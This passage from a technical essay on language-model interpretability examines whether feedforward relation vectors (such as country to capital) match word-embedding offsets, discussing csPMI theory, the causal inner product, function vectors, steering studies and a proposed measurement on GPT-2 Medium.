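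The same argument applies to a language model, with prefixes in place of context words. If the final states span the space, $u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}}$ equals $u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{China}}$ if and only if the odds of Warsaw against Poland match those of Beijing against China after every prefix. If the offsets point in the same direction but differ in length, the log-odds are proportional, so any prefix that makes Warsaw more likely than Poland also makes Beijing more likely than China.

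Neither condition can hold exactly in practice. The word "Vistula" should favour Warsaw over Poland, because the river flows through Warsaw, but it should have no matching effect on Beijing and China. Such exceptions are easy to construct. After the prefix "Warsaw China Warsaw China Warsaw", a model that has learned to continue patterns will normally score Warsaw above Poland and China above Beijing, because neither Poland nor Beijing has appeared. This could not happen if the offsets were exactly parallel. At best, each offset can consist of a part that all pairs share and a part specific to the pair.

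Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that one can check from word counts alone. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

$$\text{csPMI}(x,y) = \text{PMI}(x,y) + \log p(x,y) = \log\, p(x \mid y)\,p(y \mid x)$$

csPMI is high when each word strongly predicts the other. Under the theorem's assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. Equal offsets have equal lengths, so every pair in an exact analogy must have the same csPMI. The full theorem also requires the other two sides of each parallelogram to match and the four words to lie in a plane. "Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies" tested the condition on vectors trained on Wikipedia, using the 14 relations from 2013. The table gives six of them.

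| Relation | Median number of co-occurrences per pair | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3,436.5 | 0.345 | 95.4% |
| Capitals, worldwide | 980 | 0.496 | 93.2% |
| Singular and plural | 342.5 | 0.590 | 87.7% |
| City and state | 4,483 | 2.979 | 74.4% |
| Opposites | 49 | 3.003 | 55.4% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 4.008 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 relations, accuracy and variance had a correlation of −0.70. Rare pairs have noisier vectors, which helps explain the result for currencies. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since the method does worse on cities and states than on countries and capitals, even though cities and states occur together more often.

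*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) rejects several steps of this theory. Word vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than they would need to reproduce the PMI values exactly, and csPMI has no evident meaning. The theory also assumes that every word is equally likely to reappear in its own context window, which is false in general. A revised version by Ethayarajh and colleagues states the assumptions explicitly and defends the last one as an approximation, citing a correlation of 0.825 between a word's overall frequency and its frequency in its own context.

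The link between PMI and trained vectors is also loose. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* compared word2vec vectors for the 10,000 most frequent words in a small corpus with vectors computed from PMI, and found correlations between 0.5 and 0.8 for most words. The theory is better at explaining why parallelograms appear, and roughly for which relations, than at predicting any particular offset.

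### Angles that the predictions do not fix

The inner product of a state and an unembedding is a score, so it has a definite meaning. The angle between two vectors is harder to interpret. Suppose we multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final state by $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of $A$ with rows and columns exchanged. Then

$$(A^{-\top} h) \cdot (A u_w) = h^\top A^{-1} A\, u_w = h \cdot u_w$$

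and no probability changes. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities. Training alone therefore can't single out one inner product as the right one.

In two dimensions, let the offset from country to capital be $\delta = (1, 0)$ and the offset from singular to plural be $(0, 1)$. They are perpendicular. Let the relation vector that a layer adds to the state be $r = (1, 0)$, which points exactly along $\delta$. Now take

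$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The capital offset stays at (1, 0), while the plural offset becomes (3, 1), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.95. The relation vector becomes (1, −3), and its cosine with the capital offset falls from 1 to 0.32. The relation vector still raises the capital's score relative to the country's by 1 point, so the model behaves as before.

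Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace such problems to a confusion between two kinds of vector. A displacement, such as a feedforward relation vector, is added to a state, while a readout, such as the difference between two unembeddings, is multiplied by a state. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, but they change differently when the coordinates change, so taking a cosine between them requires choosing an inner product.

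The inner product of $r$ and $\delta$ is the same for every choice of $A$, because it is the change in the log-odds. If $r$ raises the odds of Warsaw over Poland, the cosine is positive in all coordinates, although a suitable $A$ can give it any value above 0 and up to 1. If $r$ doesn't change the odds, the cosine is always 0. Parallel offsets between unembeddings also stay parallel under every $A$. An exact parallelogram therefore depends only on the predictions, but the nearest word by cosine also depends on the coordinates. The same is true of word2vec, where one can transform the word vectors by $A$ and the context vectors by $A^{-\top}$.

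Marconato and colleagues proved a related result in 2024. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), under specific conditions such linear properties hold either in all models that make the same predictions or in none. The theorem would mean that parallel unembedding offsets are not just an accident of one training run. It would not extend to feedforward relation vectors, because two networks can compute the same final states in different ways. One may add a shared vector to the state for Poland, while another retrieves Warsaw at the position of the country's name and copies it forward.

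Yao and colleagues accept that GPT-2's angles are facts about its particular weights, but they say that anyone who wants to draw a wider conclusion has to show that the angles are stable across random starting points and training runs. The angles of a real model can also be changed without changing its predictions. GPT-J rescales each coordinate of its state just before the unembedding, so one could triple the first coordinate of every unembedding, divide the first coordinate of the rescaled state by three, and get a model with different angles and identical predictions.

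### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues respond by choosing an inner product that fits the meanings of words. They treat a concept as anything that can be changed in the output without changing the rest, such as gender. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. In a causal inner product, the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular.

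This requirement also determines which vector to add to a state. Let $\gamma_W$ be the unembedding direction of concept $W$, for instance the shared direction of queen − king and woman − man. A vector $r_W$ that changes $W$ and nothing else has to satisfy

$$r_W \cdot \gamma_W > 0, \qquad r_W \cdot \gamma_Z = 0 \ \text{ for every separable } Z$$

The causal inner product of $a$ and $b$ can be written as $a^\top M b$. The vector $r_W = M\gamma_W$ then meets both conditions, because $\gamma_W^\top M \gamma_Z = 0$. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it is the only direction that does. Changing the relation in the output without changing anything else therefore requires $M\gamma_W$, which generally points in a different direction from $\gamma_W$.

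To find $M$, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that the word is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption does not fix $M$ completely, so they take the simplest matrix it allows, the inverse covariance of the unembeddings:

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top\, \text{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, b$$

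The covariance measures how widely the unembeddings spread in each direction, so dividing by it gives less weight to directions in which tokens vary a lot. This also solves the coordinate problem, because replacing each $u$ by $Au$ changes the covariance to $A\,\text{Cov}(u)A^\top$, and the factors of $A$ cancel in $\langle Aa, Ab \rangle_C$.

The same correction gives a stable cosine between a relation vector $r$ and an unembedding offset $\delta$:

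$$\frac{r \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{r^\top \text{Cov}(u)\, r}\ \sqrt{\delta^\top \text{Cov}(u)^{-1} \delta}}$$

Adding $r$ to a state changes the score of each token $w$ by $u_w \cdot r$, and adding $\text{Cov}(u)^{-1}\delta$ changes it by $u_w \cdot \text{Cov}(u)^{-1}\delta$. The expression is the correlation between these two sets of changes across the vocabulary, so it does not depend on the coordinates.

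#### Tests on word pairs

Park and colleagues tested the framework on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They used 27 concepts, mostly relations from BATS such as plurals, and kept only words that are single tokens. This left between 4 and 63 pairs per concept, including 15 country-capital pairs from Merullo and colleagues' list. For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and projected the pair's own offset onto that average.

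For 26 of the concepts, including countries and capitals, the offsets agreed with the average much better than 100,000 differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. But the random baseline is weak. Unlike Fournier and colleagues, Park and colleagues did not shuffle the pairs, so their result does not show that the offsets link each country to its own capital.

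Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, which Park and colleagues tentatively attribute to the initial weights or a side effect of training. The ordinary inner product failed mainly on the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In the smaller Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product separated the concepts.

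They then added $\text{Cov}(u)^{-1}\gamma_W$ to the final state. The expected next word in all 15 contexts was "king", as in "Long live the". Adding the male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left "King" against "king" almost unchanged, as the theory predicts. For "Long live the", a large enough addition made "queen" the top token. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top token changed from "king" to "woman", so the vector favoured female words in general and the rest of the state determined which one ranked highest. Merullo and colleagues' capital vector appears to work the same way, with the state determining which capital is chosen. There was no comparable test of the country-to-capital vector, because none of the contexts had a country as the expected next word.

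#### Objections to the evidence

Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so near-perpendicularity may be weak evidence about meaning. Golechha and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where the theory predicts none. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the covariance correction can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts are not separable.

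Exceptions to the pattern may therefore be more informative than the pattern itself. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *When Language Representations Interact*. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the remaining overlaps followed linguistic similarity. Adding a language vector shifted the log-odds in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

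Golechha and colleagues' objection concerns angles between different concepts. Relation vectors depend on whether offsets within one relation are parallel, which is less likely to happen by chance in high dimensions. Word pairs cause a different problem, because one pair can stand for several relations at once. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that "king" and "queen" also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring playing cards. Averaging over many pairs removes the effects of initials and playing cards, but it keeps anything common to all the pairs. Every capital is also a city in its country, so fifteen country–capital pairs can't separate "capital of" from "city in" without other cities as a control.

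Many concepts have no word pairs. Nguyen and Leng use truthfulness as an example, since no single token makes a statement true or false. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal.

### From parallel offsets to a relation vector

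If the unembedding offsets of a relation have a common part, using it to explain feedforward relation vectors requires showing that a single vector can move every country to its capital, and that training leads the network to add this vector. The first claim holds under much weaker conditions than parallel offsets, and it does not imply the second.

Adding $r$ raises Warsaw against Poland by $r \cdot (u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}})$. If the offsets of the various countries are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, some $r$ gives every one of these products any value we like. The state of GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 dimensions, so independence is easy to achieve for the 248 countries and territories that Merullo and colleagues used. Parallel offsets merely make $r$ shorter. If $n$ offsets have length 1 and every two have a cosine of $c$, the shortest $r$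 that raises each capital by 1 point has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,c}}$$

With 248 countries, this length is 1 for parallel offsets and about 15.7 for perpendicular ones. At a cosine of 0.2, roughly the average that Fournier and colleagues measured for word2vec's factual relations, it is about 2.2, so weakly parallel offsets work almost as well as exactly parallel ones. Shuffled pairs, whose offsets are nearly as parallel, would give a similar length. A short vector from the region of countries to the region of capitals is enough, provided the state already favours the right capital over the others. A useful shared vector can therefore exist even if GPT-2's token embeddings don't pair countries with their capitals consistently.

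Gradient descent gives some reason to expect the network to write this vector. During training on a prefix that continues with "Warsaw", the loss falls fastest when the final state moves in the direction

$$u_{\text{Warsaw}} - \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, u_w$$

If nearly all the probability is on Poland and Warsaw, this is $P(\text{Poland} \mid x)\,(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}})$, so training pushes the state along the unembedding offset. In the last feedforward layer, ignoring the final rescaling, plain gradient descent adds this push to each stored value vector in proportion to the vector's coefficient $m_i$. A value vector that is active for every country accumulates the sum of the offsets. The part the offsets share grows, and the country-specific parts partly cancel.

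But a value vector that is active only for Poland collects Poland's own offset, and many such vectors make a lookup table. Both solutions reduce the loss. Which one the network reaches depends on which patterns activate its value vectors, and the unembedding doesn't determine that. Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a model forms a linear representation and whether its later computation uses it, and the same distinction applies here. We can infer from parallel unembeddings which additions would work, but we need experiments on the feedforward layers to learn whether the model performs them.

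In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training more formally, assuming that prefixes and next tokens both arise from the same hidden concepts. Under this assumption, according to Nguyen and Leng, the concepts appear as linear structure in the learned representations. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the use of softmax with the standard cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. A skip-gram model with a full softmax uses the same combination, so the result supports a common origin for linear structure in both kinds of model.

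However, this result and the theory of Park and colleagues cover only the last layer, because both start from the formula that multiplies a final state by an unembedding. In GPT-2 Medium, the change from Poland to Warsaw happens in layer 19, and the formula applies there only if the last four layers pass the added vector on more or less unchanged. According to Lee and colleagues, experiments often find linear structure clearest in the middle layers and weaker at the end. If the unembedding were the only cause, the structure should be clearest at the end, and they list this mismatch as an open problem.

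In 2025 work that Lee and colleagues summarise, Merullo and co-authors examined Hernandez and colleagues' affine maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The maps tended to fit relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, and to fail for rare combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Word2vec shows a similar pattern, with accuracy of about 95% on common capitals and 9% on currencies. Frequent co-occurrence may therefore help to produce regular structure in both systems. This is weak evidence that the two are the same phenomenon, because an affine map need not be a constant offset and frequent repetition makes almost any association easier to learn. Lee and colleagues also note that the link with co-occurrence may not be causal.

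### What weight tying predicts

An input embedding is the first state at its position, so the difference between two input embeddings is a displacement, like a relation vector. The difference between the same two words' unembedding vectors is a readout direction, used to compute the difference between their logits. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so the two differences are numerically identical. Comparing a relation vector with the offset between two words in GPT-2 therefore doesn't distinguish whether the vector resembles a displacement between embeddings or a readout direction.

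Tying also lets the model do word2vec's arithmetic literally. Let $e_w$ be the shared vector of token $w$, and suppose that attention copies $e_{\text{Poland}}$ unchanged to the last position. The unembedding then scores each token by $e_w \cdot e_{\text{Poland}}$. If the vectors are about equally long, Poland scores highest, because no other vector of that length has a larger inner product with $e_{\text{Poland}}$. Adding $e_{\text{Warsaw}} - e_{\text{Poland}}$ turns the state into $e_{\text{Warsaw}}$, which decodes as Warsaw for the same reason. In an untied model, a copied input embedding has no particular reason to decode as its own word, so some layer has to translate it first. This kind of arithmetic should therefore be more common in tied models.

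A tied model can't rely on raw copies for everything, though. Since $e_w \cdot e_x = e_x \cdot e_w$, the embedding of "San" would raise the logit of "Francisco" as much as the embedding of "Francisco" raises the logit of "San". English word order is not symmetric, so the layers in between have to change the embeddings before they reach the unembedding. After that, the state that represents Poland at the last position may no longer resemble $e_{\text{Poland}}$, and there is much less reason to expect the prediction to hold.

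The weaker results in GPT-J have several possible explanations, and whether a model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices is only one of them. Parallel unembedding offsets don't seem to need tying, since Park and colleagues found them in LLaMA-2, which has separate matrices. Marinov and colleagues likewise found stable language directions in Qwen3-4B, which ties its matrices, and in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which don't. Park and colleagues suggest that tying may be why the ordinary inner product fails in Gemma-2B. Adding a constant vector to every unembedding leaves the softmax unchanged, but in a tied model it also changes every input embedding, so the position of the origin matters.

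None of these comparisons changes only the tying. A clean test would be to train the same network twice on the same text, once tied and once untied, and repeat the transfer of vectors between countries in both. Comparing the tied Qwen3-4B with its untied 8-billion-parameter sibling would take less compute, but their sizes differ too. If the transfer worked equally well in both, tying could not explain the mechanism. In the untied network, one could also compare the relation vector with each of the input and output offsets. A match with the output offset alone would mean that the layer adjusts scores, which any layer that changes the answer must do. A match with the input offset would be much closer to the arithmetic of word2vec.

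## Whether the two vectors point in the same direction

No published work seems to have measured the angle between a feedforward relation vector and an embedding offset, though such a measurement would be easy to miss. Researchers have examined close relatives of these vectors, mainly function vectors and differences between hidden states. How much we can infer from their results depends on how they measured alignment, because two vectors can be aligned by one measure and not by another.

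### Three tests that can disagree

The most direct test is to average the offsets of many pairs, such as Warsaw − Poland and Beijing − China, and compute the cosine between this average and the relation vector. Another test is to decode the relation vector through the unembedding, as the logit lens does with hidden states, and check whether it favours the same words as the offset. A third is to insert the offset where the relation vector would go and see whether the model still gives the right answers.

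A model with three dimensions and three tokens is enough to show that the tests can give different results. Let the unembeddings of Poland, Warsaw and the comma be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that $u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Poland}}$ is (−1, 1, 0). The state is (3, 1, 0), which decodes as Poland. The table shows the result of adding each of four vectors to the state, leaving out the final rescaling.

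| Vector added | Cosine with the offset | Gain of Warsaw over Poland | Vector alone decodes as | Top token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 2, 0) | 1 | 4 | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| (0, 4, 0) | 0.71 | 4 | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| (−2, 2, 20) | 0.14 | 4 | comma | comma |
| (−0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | Warsaw | Poland |

The vectors (−2, 2, 0) and (−2, 2, 20) both shift the log-odds of Warsaw against Poland by exactly 4, because the offset is zero in the third coordinate. But (−2, 2, 20) has a length of about 20.2, so its cosine with the offset is only 0.14. In this model the comma token uses the third coordinate, so the vector makes the model answer wrongly. If no token used that coordinate, the same vector would decode as Warsaw and produce Warsaw, and its cosine would still be 0.14. The vector (−0.5, 0.5, 0), by contrast, points exactly along the offset but is too short to change the answer.

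The vector (0, 4, 0) raises Warsaw without lowering Poland. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-2's layers usually change the top token this way, by raising the new one. If that also holds for capitals, the cosine with Warsaw − Poland will be well below 1 even in the best case.

The cosine with a pair's own unembedding offset also contains less information than it seems to. If $o$ is the relation vector, $\delta$ the offset and $\Delta$ the gain in log-odds, then

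$$\cos(o, \delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\|o\|\,\|\delta\|}$$

Any layer that changes the answer from Poland to Warsaw has a positive $\Delta$, so the cosine must be positive too. Its size measures only how much of the vector's length contributes to the gain. Comparisons that could come out negative are more informative, such as the cosine between Poland's relation vector and the offsets of other countries, or the cosine with the input embeddings of a model that doesn't tie its matrices.

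### How large a cosine to expect

The cosine between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, which is 0.031 for GPT-2 Medium (1,024 dimensions) and 0.036 for GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions). In GPT-2 Small, Lv and colleagues measured cosines of 0.048 and 0.034 between a feedforward output and the unembeddings of the country and the capital, respectively. These are no larger than one would expect from a random vector.

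At the other end, the offsets themselves limit how well any single vector can match them. Take $n$ offsets, scale each to length 1, and let $c$ be the average cosine between two of them. The average cosine between one vector and all the offsets can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

and a vector reaches this limit by pointing along their average. Fournier and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.198 for word2vec's factual relations, which have 50 pairs each. With these numbers the limit is 0.46. For inflection, where the average cosine was 0.295, it is 0.56. So a relation vector with an average cosine of 0.4 would be close to the best possible match, although the figure looks mediocre.

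The limit is also hardly lower for shuffled pairs. Their average cosine is 0.170, which gives a limit of 0.43. With this measure, it would be almost impossible to tell a vector that captures "capital of" from one that merely points from countries towards capitals.

Comparing the relation vector with the average offset removes the limit but loses the pairing altogether, since

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_{\text{capital } i} - v_{\text{country } i}) = \text{average capital} - \text{average country}$$

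Shuffling the capitals among the countries doesn't change the average offset. A cosine of 1 with this average would therefore show that the feedforward layer moves the state from the region of countries to the region of capitals, but not whether it matches each country with its own capital. To see whether a layer treats Poland differently from China, we need to look at the part of its output that varies between countries.

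The average offset may not be the best direction to compare with, either. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) reports that the average cosine between offsets within a relation is similar to that of randomly chosen tokens. The paper instead fits a plane that separates the target words from other words by the widest possible margin, and uses the direction perpendicular to it. According to the paper, this works because the direction raises the cosine of the target words and lowers that of the source words and unrelated words, not because it accurately predicts where the related word is. A feedforward vector has to change the scores in much the same way, raising the capitals above the country and everything else, so it might match such a separating direction better than it matches the average offset, even in word2vec-like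 embeddings.

### Rebuilding function vectors from words

Todd and colleagues reasoned that if a function vector were an ordinary embedding offset, it should work by raising the scores of certain words, such as capital cities. So they decoded each function vector into a probability for every token.

For most tasks, the vector's top decoded words come from the right category. The vector for capitals decodes to Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, and the vector for a person's sport decodes to basketball, football, soccer, baseball and tennis. But the vector for a country's currency decodes to "Japanese", "Chinese" and other words that are not currencies, and the vectors for translation decode to fragments with no apparent meaning.

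They then tried to rebuild each task's vector from only the tokens it decodes to. They searched for one vector that decodes to the same probabilities for the top 100 tokens, and another that matches the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens. They inserted the rebuilt vectors into prompts without examples, as they had the originals.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
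|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country and capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The original vectors averaged 52% over the six tasks, the copies from 100 tokens 17%, and the copies from all tokens 33%. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain information beyond the words they favour and are therefore distinct from offsets between word embeddings.

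The result for the top 100 tokens supports the first part of this conclusion. Fixing the relative scores of 100 tokens leaves most of a vector's thousands of dimensions unconstrained, and the copies mostly fail. The result for all tokens is harder to interpret. A copy that matched all the probabilities exactly would also match the scores, up to a constant, for tens of thousands of tokens. Because that is many more tokens than the vector has dimensions, the match would normally determine the whole vector, apart from what the final normalisation discards, such as its length. The full set of decoded probabilities therefore contains nearly all the information in the vector, and a perfect copy could fail only because it had the wrong length.

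The copies were not perfect. The search method gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so two vectors with almost the same probabilities can still differ considerably. The missing information may be in the scores of unlikely tokens, in the vector's length, or in both. For translation into French, the top words are nonsense, yet the copy made from all tokens did nearly as well as the original, so the top words can be a poor guide.

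Capitals are the only task in which the copy from 100 words did better than the copy from all tokens. The standard deviations are large, at 18.5 and 15.1 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, the copy built from only the function vector's top 100 words, many of them presumably capitals, made the model give the right capital more than half the time. Of the six tasks, this one has the function vector that behaves most like an embedding offset pointing towards capitals.

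Even so, for both antonyms and capitals, the words that a function vector decodes to are not the words whose probability it raises most. For the word "static", the antonym vector raised the log probability of "evolving" by 4.0, but that of "counterpart", one of the top words in the decoded vector, by only 0.4. Decoding should describe feedforward relation vectors better because fewer layers follow them, although complete feedforward outputs rarely decode to anything recognisable.

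### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, from April 2026, compares steering with decoding in newer models. It covers 12 tasks, each worded eight ways, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each function vector is the average state at one layer after 15 prompts with examples minus the average after 15 prompts without examples, which differs from the method of Todd and colleagues. The study adds the vector, multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 5, and reports the best result over all layers and multipliers.

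To measure decoding, the study applies the logit lens to the states of unsteered prompts and records how often the right answer is among the top ten tokens at the best layer. A task counts as steerable or decodable if the corresponding accuracy exceeds 10%. Of 72 combinations of task and model, 10 were steerable but not decodable, and only three, all in Mistral, were decodable but not steerable. The asymmetry is real, but the paper overstates it by calling it universal. The paper also claims that steering is at least as accurate as the lens in every task and model, which is hard to reconcile with the three exceptions.

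The 10 cases show only that the model can reach an answer that the lens doesn't find in its unsteered states. They don't show that the steering vectors point away from the answers, because the lens reads states without the vector added. The study tried a correction for differences between layers, which closed only one of 14 such gaps. But the correction can only stretch and shift each coordinate, so it would not help if a layer had rotated its vectors. A small neural network trained to read the states found the answer in five of the 10 cases.

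The study also decoded the vectors themselves, which gives more direct evidence about their direction. The top 50 tokens were incoherent in every model, even where steering worked more than 90% of the time, whereas Todd and colleagues found recognisable words for most tasks. The vectors may differ because an average difference between states contains everything that sets a prompt with examples apart from one without, including its format and length, while Todd and colleagues kept only the heads that raise the probability of the right answer. The layer also matters, because the study's vectors worked best between layers 2 and 8, where the logit lens usually gives nonsense for any vector.

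The other measurement applies the lens after steering. In Mistral, adding the vector made the right answer readable in intermediate layers, raising lens accuracy by up to 0.91. In Llama and Gemma, steering worked just as well for the tasks with unreadable answers, but the lens results barely changed. If this is right, an added vector can carry out a task in one model by making the states resemble the answer, as an embedding offset would, and in another model by some other means that doesn't make the answer readable until late in the network.

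The study also suggests that cosines are poor evidence that two vectors do the same job. It took vectors from different wordings of the same task and tested whether the vector from one wording worked with another. After accounting for the task, the cosine between the two vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in success. The study also cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all caused the same behaviour. So even if the embedding offset could replace the feedforward relation vector without loss, the two might point in quite different directions.

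### Offsets between hidden states

An offset between hidden states is natural to compare with a feedforward vector because both are displacements within the same running vector. For capitals in Llama-2-7b, Feucht and colleagues raised accuracy on the parallelogram test from 47% to 80% by transforming the hidden states with attention heads that copy the meanings of words.

The transformation multiplies a state $x$ by a sum of matrices:

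$$Lx = \sum_{h} O_h V_h\, x$$

Here $V_h$ extracts information from the state for head $h$, and $O_h$ determines what the head writes back. The sum runs over 80 "concept" heads from different layers. For capitals, arithmetic on the transformed states was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples.

The improvement depends on which attention heads the transformation uses. Summing over all heads worked less well for capitals and family words than summing over the concept heads. Heads that copy exact spelling did better on changes such as "code" to "coding". Nouns and their plurals formed parallelograms under both kinds of transformation, perhaps because a plural differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling. A relation can therefore have more than one offset, and a feedforward vector might match only one of them.

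Feucht and colleagues then kept only the strongest 256 of the transformation's 4,096 dimensions, without losing accuracy. Two vectors could therefore agree in the dimensions that represent meaning and still have a low cosine in the full space. Suppose a relation vector and an offset agree perfectly in these 256 dimensions and are unrelated elsewhere, and each has one sixteenth of its squared length in them, as a random vector would. If we treat the transformation as a simple projection, their cosine would be 1 in the smaller space and about 0.06 in the full one. Lv and colleagues measured tiny cosines in GPT-2 Small, but the vectors they compared might still agree in this way.

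The short list of candidate answers and the choice of the best layer make Feucht and colleagues' test easier than the 2013 test. But the test is also harder in that Feucht and colleagues seem to have kept the question words as possible answers, since they report that wrong answers were often question words.

Lee and Vijayan's regressions predicted the state at an answer along single directions, and the fits were nearly perfect. Besides shuffling the answers, they also replaced each answer, as a second control, with a neutral token from the same prompt, such as a "Q" or a line break. The regressions then explained at most 9% of the variation. This makes it less likely that the nearly perfect fits reflect some feature common to the whole prompt, because the neutral tokens would have it too.

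The controls don't rule out the possibility that the regression fits well because of each example's position in the prompt. Each prompt has five worked examples, and the data combine all five positions. States often change systematically as a prompt goes on. If a direction tracked how many examples came before, the question word, separator and answer in one example would have similar values along it, and the regression would fit well. Shuffling the answers across examples would destroy the fit, and so would taking a neutral token from a different part of the prompt. A better control would shuffle answers only among examples in the same position. If the regression still fit well, position would explain it.

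The results are also probably too similar across tasks to tell us much about what distinguishes the relations. In GPT-J, the best three directions explained between 95% and 98% of the variation for every task, including capitals, companies' products, synonyms and antonyms. A constant offset can't represent synonyms or antonyms, but the regression is more flexible than an offset, so this is not a contradiction.

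Lee and Vijayan also tested whether the model uses these directions. They doubled the separator's component along the best three directions in five successive layers, and made changes of equal size along the worst three. For capitals, changing the best three altered GPT-J's answer in 99% of prompts and Gemma's in 72%, while changing the worst three altered them in 1% and 0%. The best directions therefore affect the answer, but the test counts any change of answer, which could include disruptions of the model's understanding of the prompt as well as switches to a different capital.

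### What the known offsets suggest

The evidence on offsets and the evidence on relation vectors can be compared for GPT-2, since both come from that family of models. In the pairing test by Fournier and colleagues, GPT-2's token embeddings did better on inflection than on facts. If the feedforward layers worked by adding embedding offsets, the transferred vector should therefore work better for past tenses than for capitals. But Merullo and colleagues found that the right past tense ranked first less often than the right capital, while the average rank was the same. Capitals thus did better than past tenses on one measure and equally well on the other, which is mild evidence against a common direction.

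This evidence is only mild because a poor pairing score doesn't rule out a strong common direction from countries to capitals, and the relation vector could be closely aligned with that direction.

Park and colleagues found a shared direction from countries to capitals in LLaMA-2's unembeddings. But nobody has shown that LLaMA-2 has a feedforward vector that transfers between countries, which could be compared with that direction.

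### A measurement that would settle it

One could make the comparison with GPT-2 Medium, the model in which the transfer works best, in four steps:

1. Choose countries whose names and capitals are single tokens, and divide them into two halves. For each country, add a large city that isn't the capital.
2. Ask for the capital of each country and save the feedforward output at the layer where the capital overtakes the country. Subtract the output at the same layer when the prompt asks the model to repeat the country's name. Call the result $o_i$ for country $i$. The subtraction removes whatever the layer adds regardless of the question.
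3. Compute the offset $\delta_i$ between capital and country from the embeddings, and again from hidden states at the same layer, with and without the transformation by Feucht and colleagues.
4. Split every vector into an average and a remainder, so that $o_i = \bar{o} + o_i'$ and $\delta_i = \bar{\delta} + \delta_i'$.

The averages show whether the layer moves countries towards capitals along the same direction as the offset. The remainders show whether it adds something specific to each country, as a lookup table would. For the remainders, one would compare the cosine between Poland's $o_i'$ and Poland's $\delta_i'$ with the cosines between Poland's $o_i'$ and other countries' $\delta_j'$. The four possible outcomes support different conclusions:

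| Averages aligned? | Remainders match their own country? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The layer adds one vector along the offset, as in word2vec's arithmetic |
| Yes | Yes | The layer adds a shared vector and also stores facts about individual countries |
| No | Yes | The layer works mainly as a lookup table |
| No | No | The vector works through later layers, or in directions that the offset doesn't include |

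Ordinary cosines depend on the choice of coordinates, so one should also compare how the two vectors change the scores of all tokens. This amounts to using an inner product corrected for the spread of the unembeddings.

Random vectors are too easy to beat as a lower baseline. Better ones would be the feedforward averages for other questions about the same countries, such as their currency or language, and the offsets from countries to their other cities. If $\bar{o}$ matched the offset to Kraków as well as the one to Warsaw, the shared direction would represent "city in" or simply "city". For an upper baseline, one would compute $\bar{o}$ on each half of the list and take the cosine between the two results, then do the same for $\bar{\delta}$. If these cosines are only 0.5, a cosine of 0.45 between $\bar{o}$ and $\bar{\delta}$ is about as high as it can be. If they are 0.95, the same 0.45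 means that most of the relation vector points in other directions.

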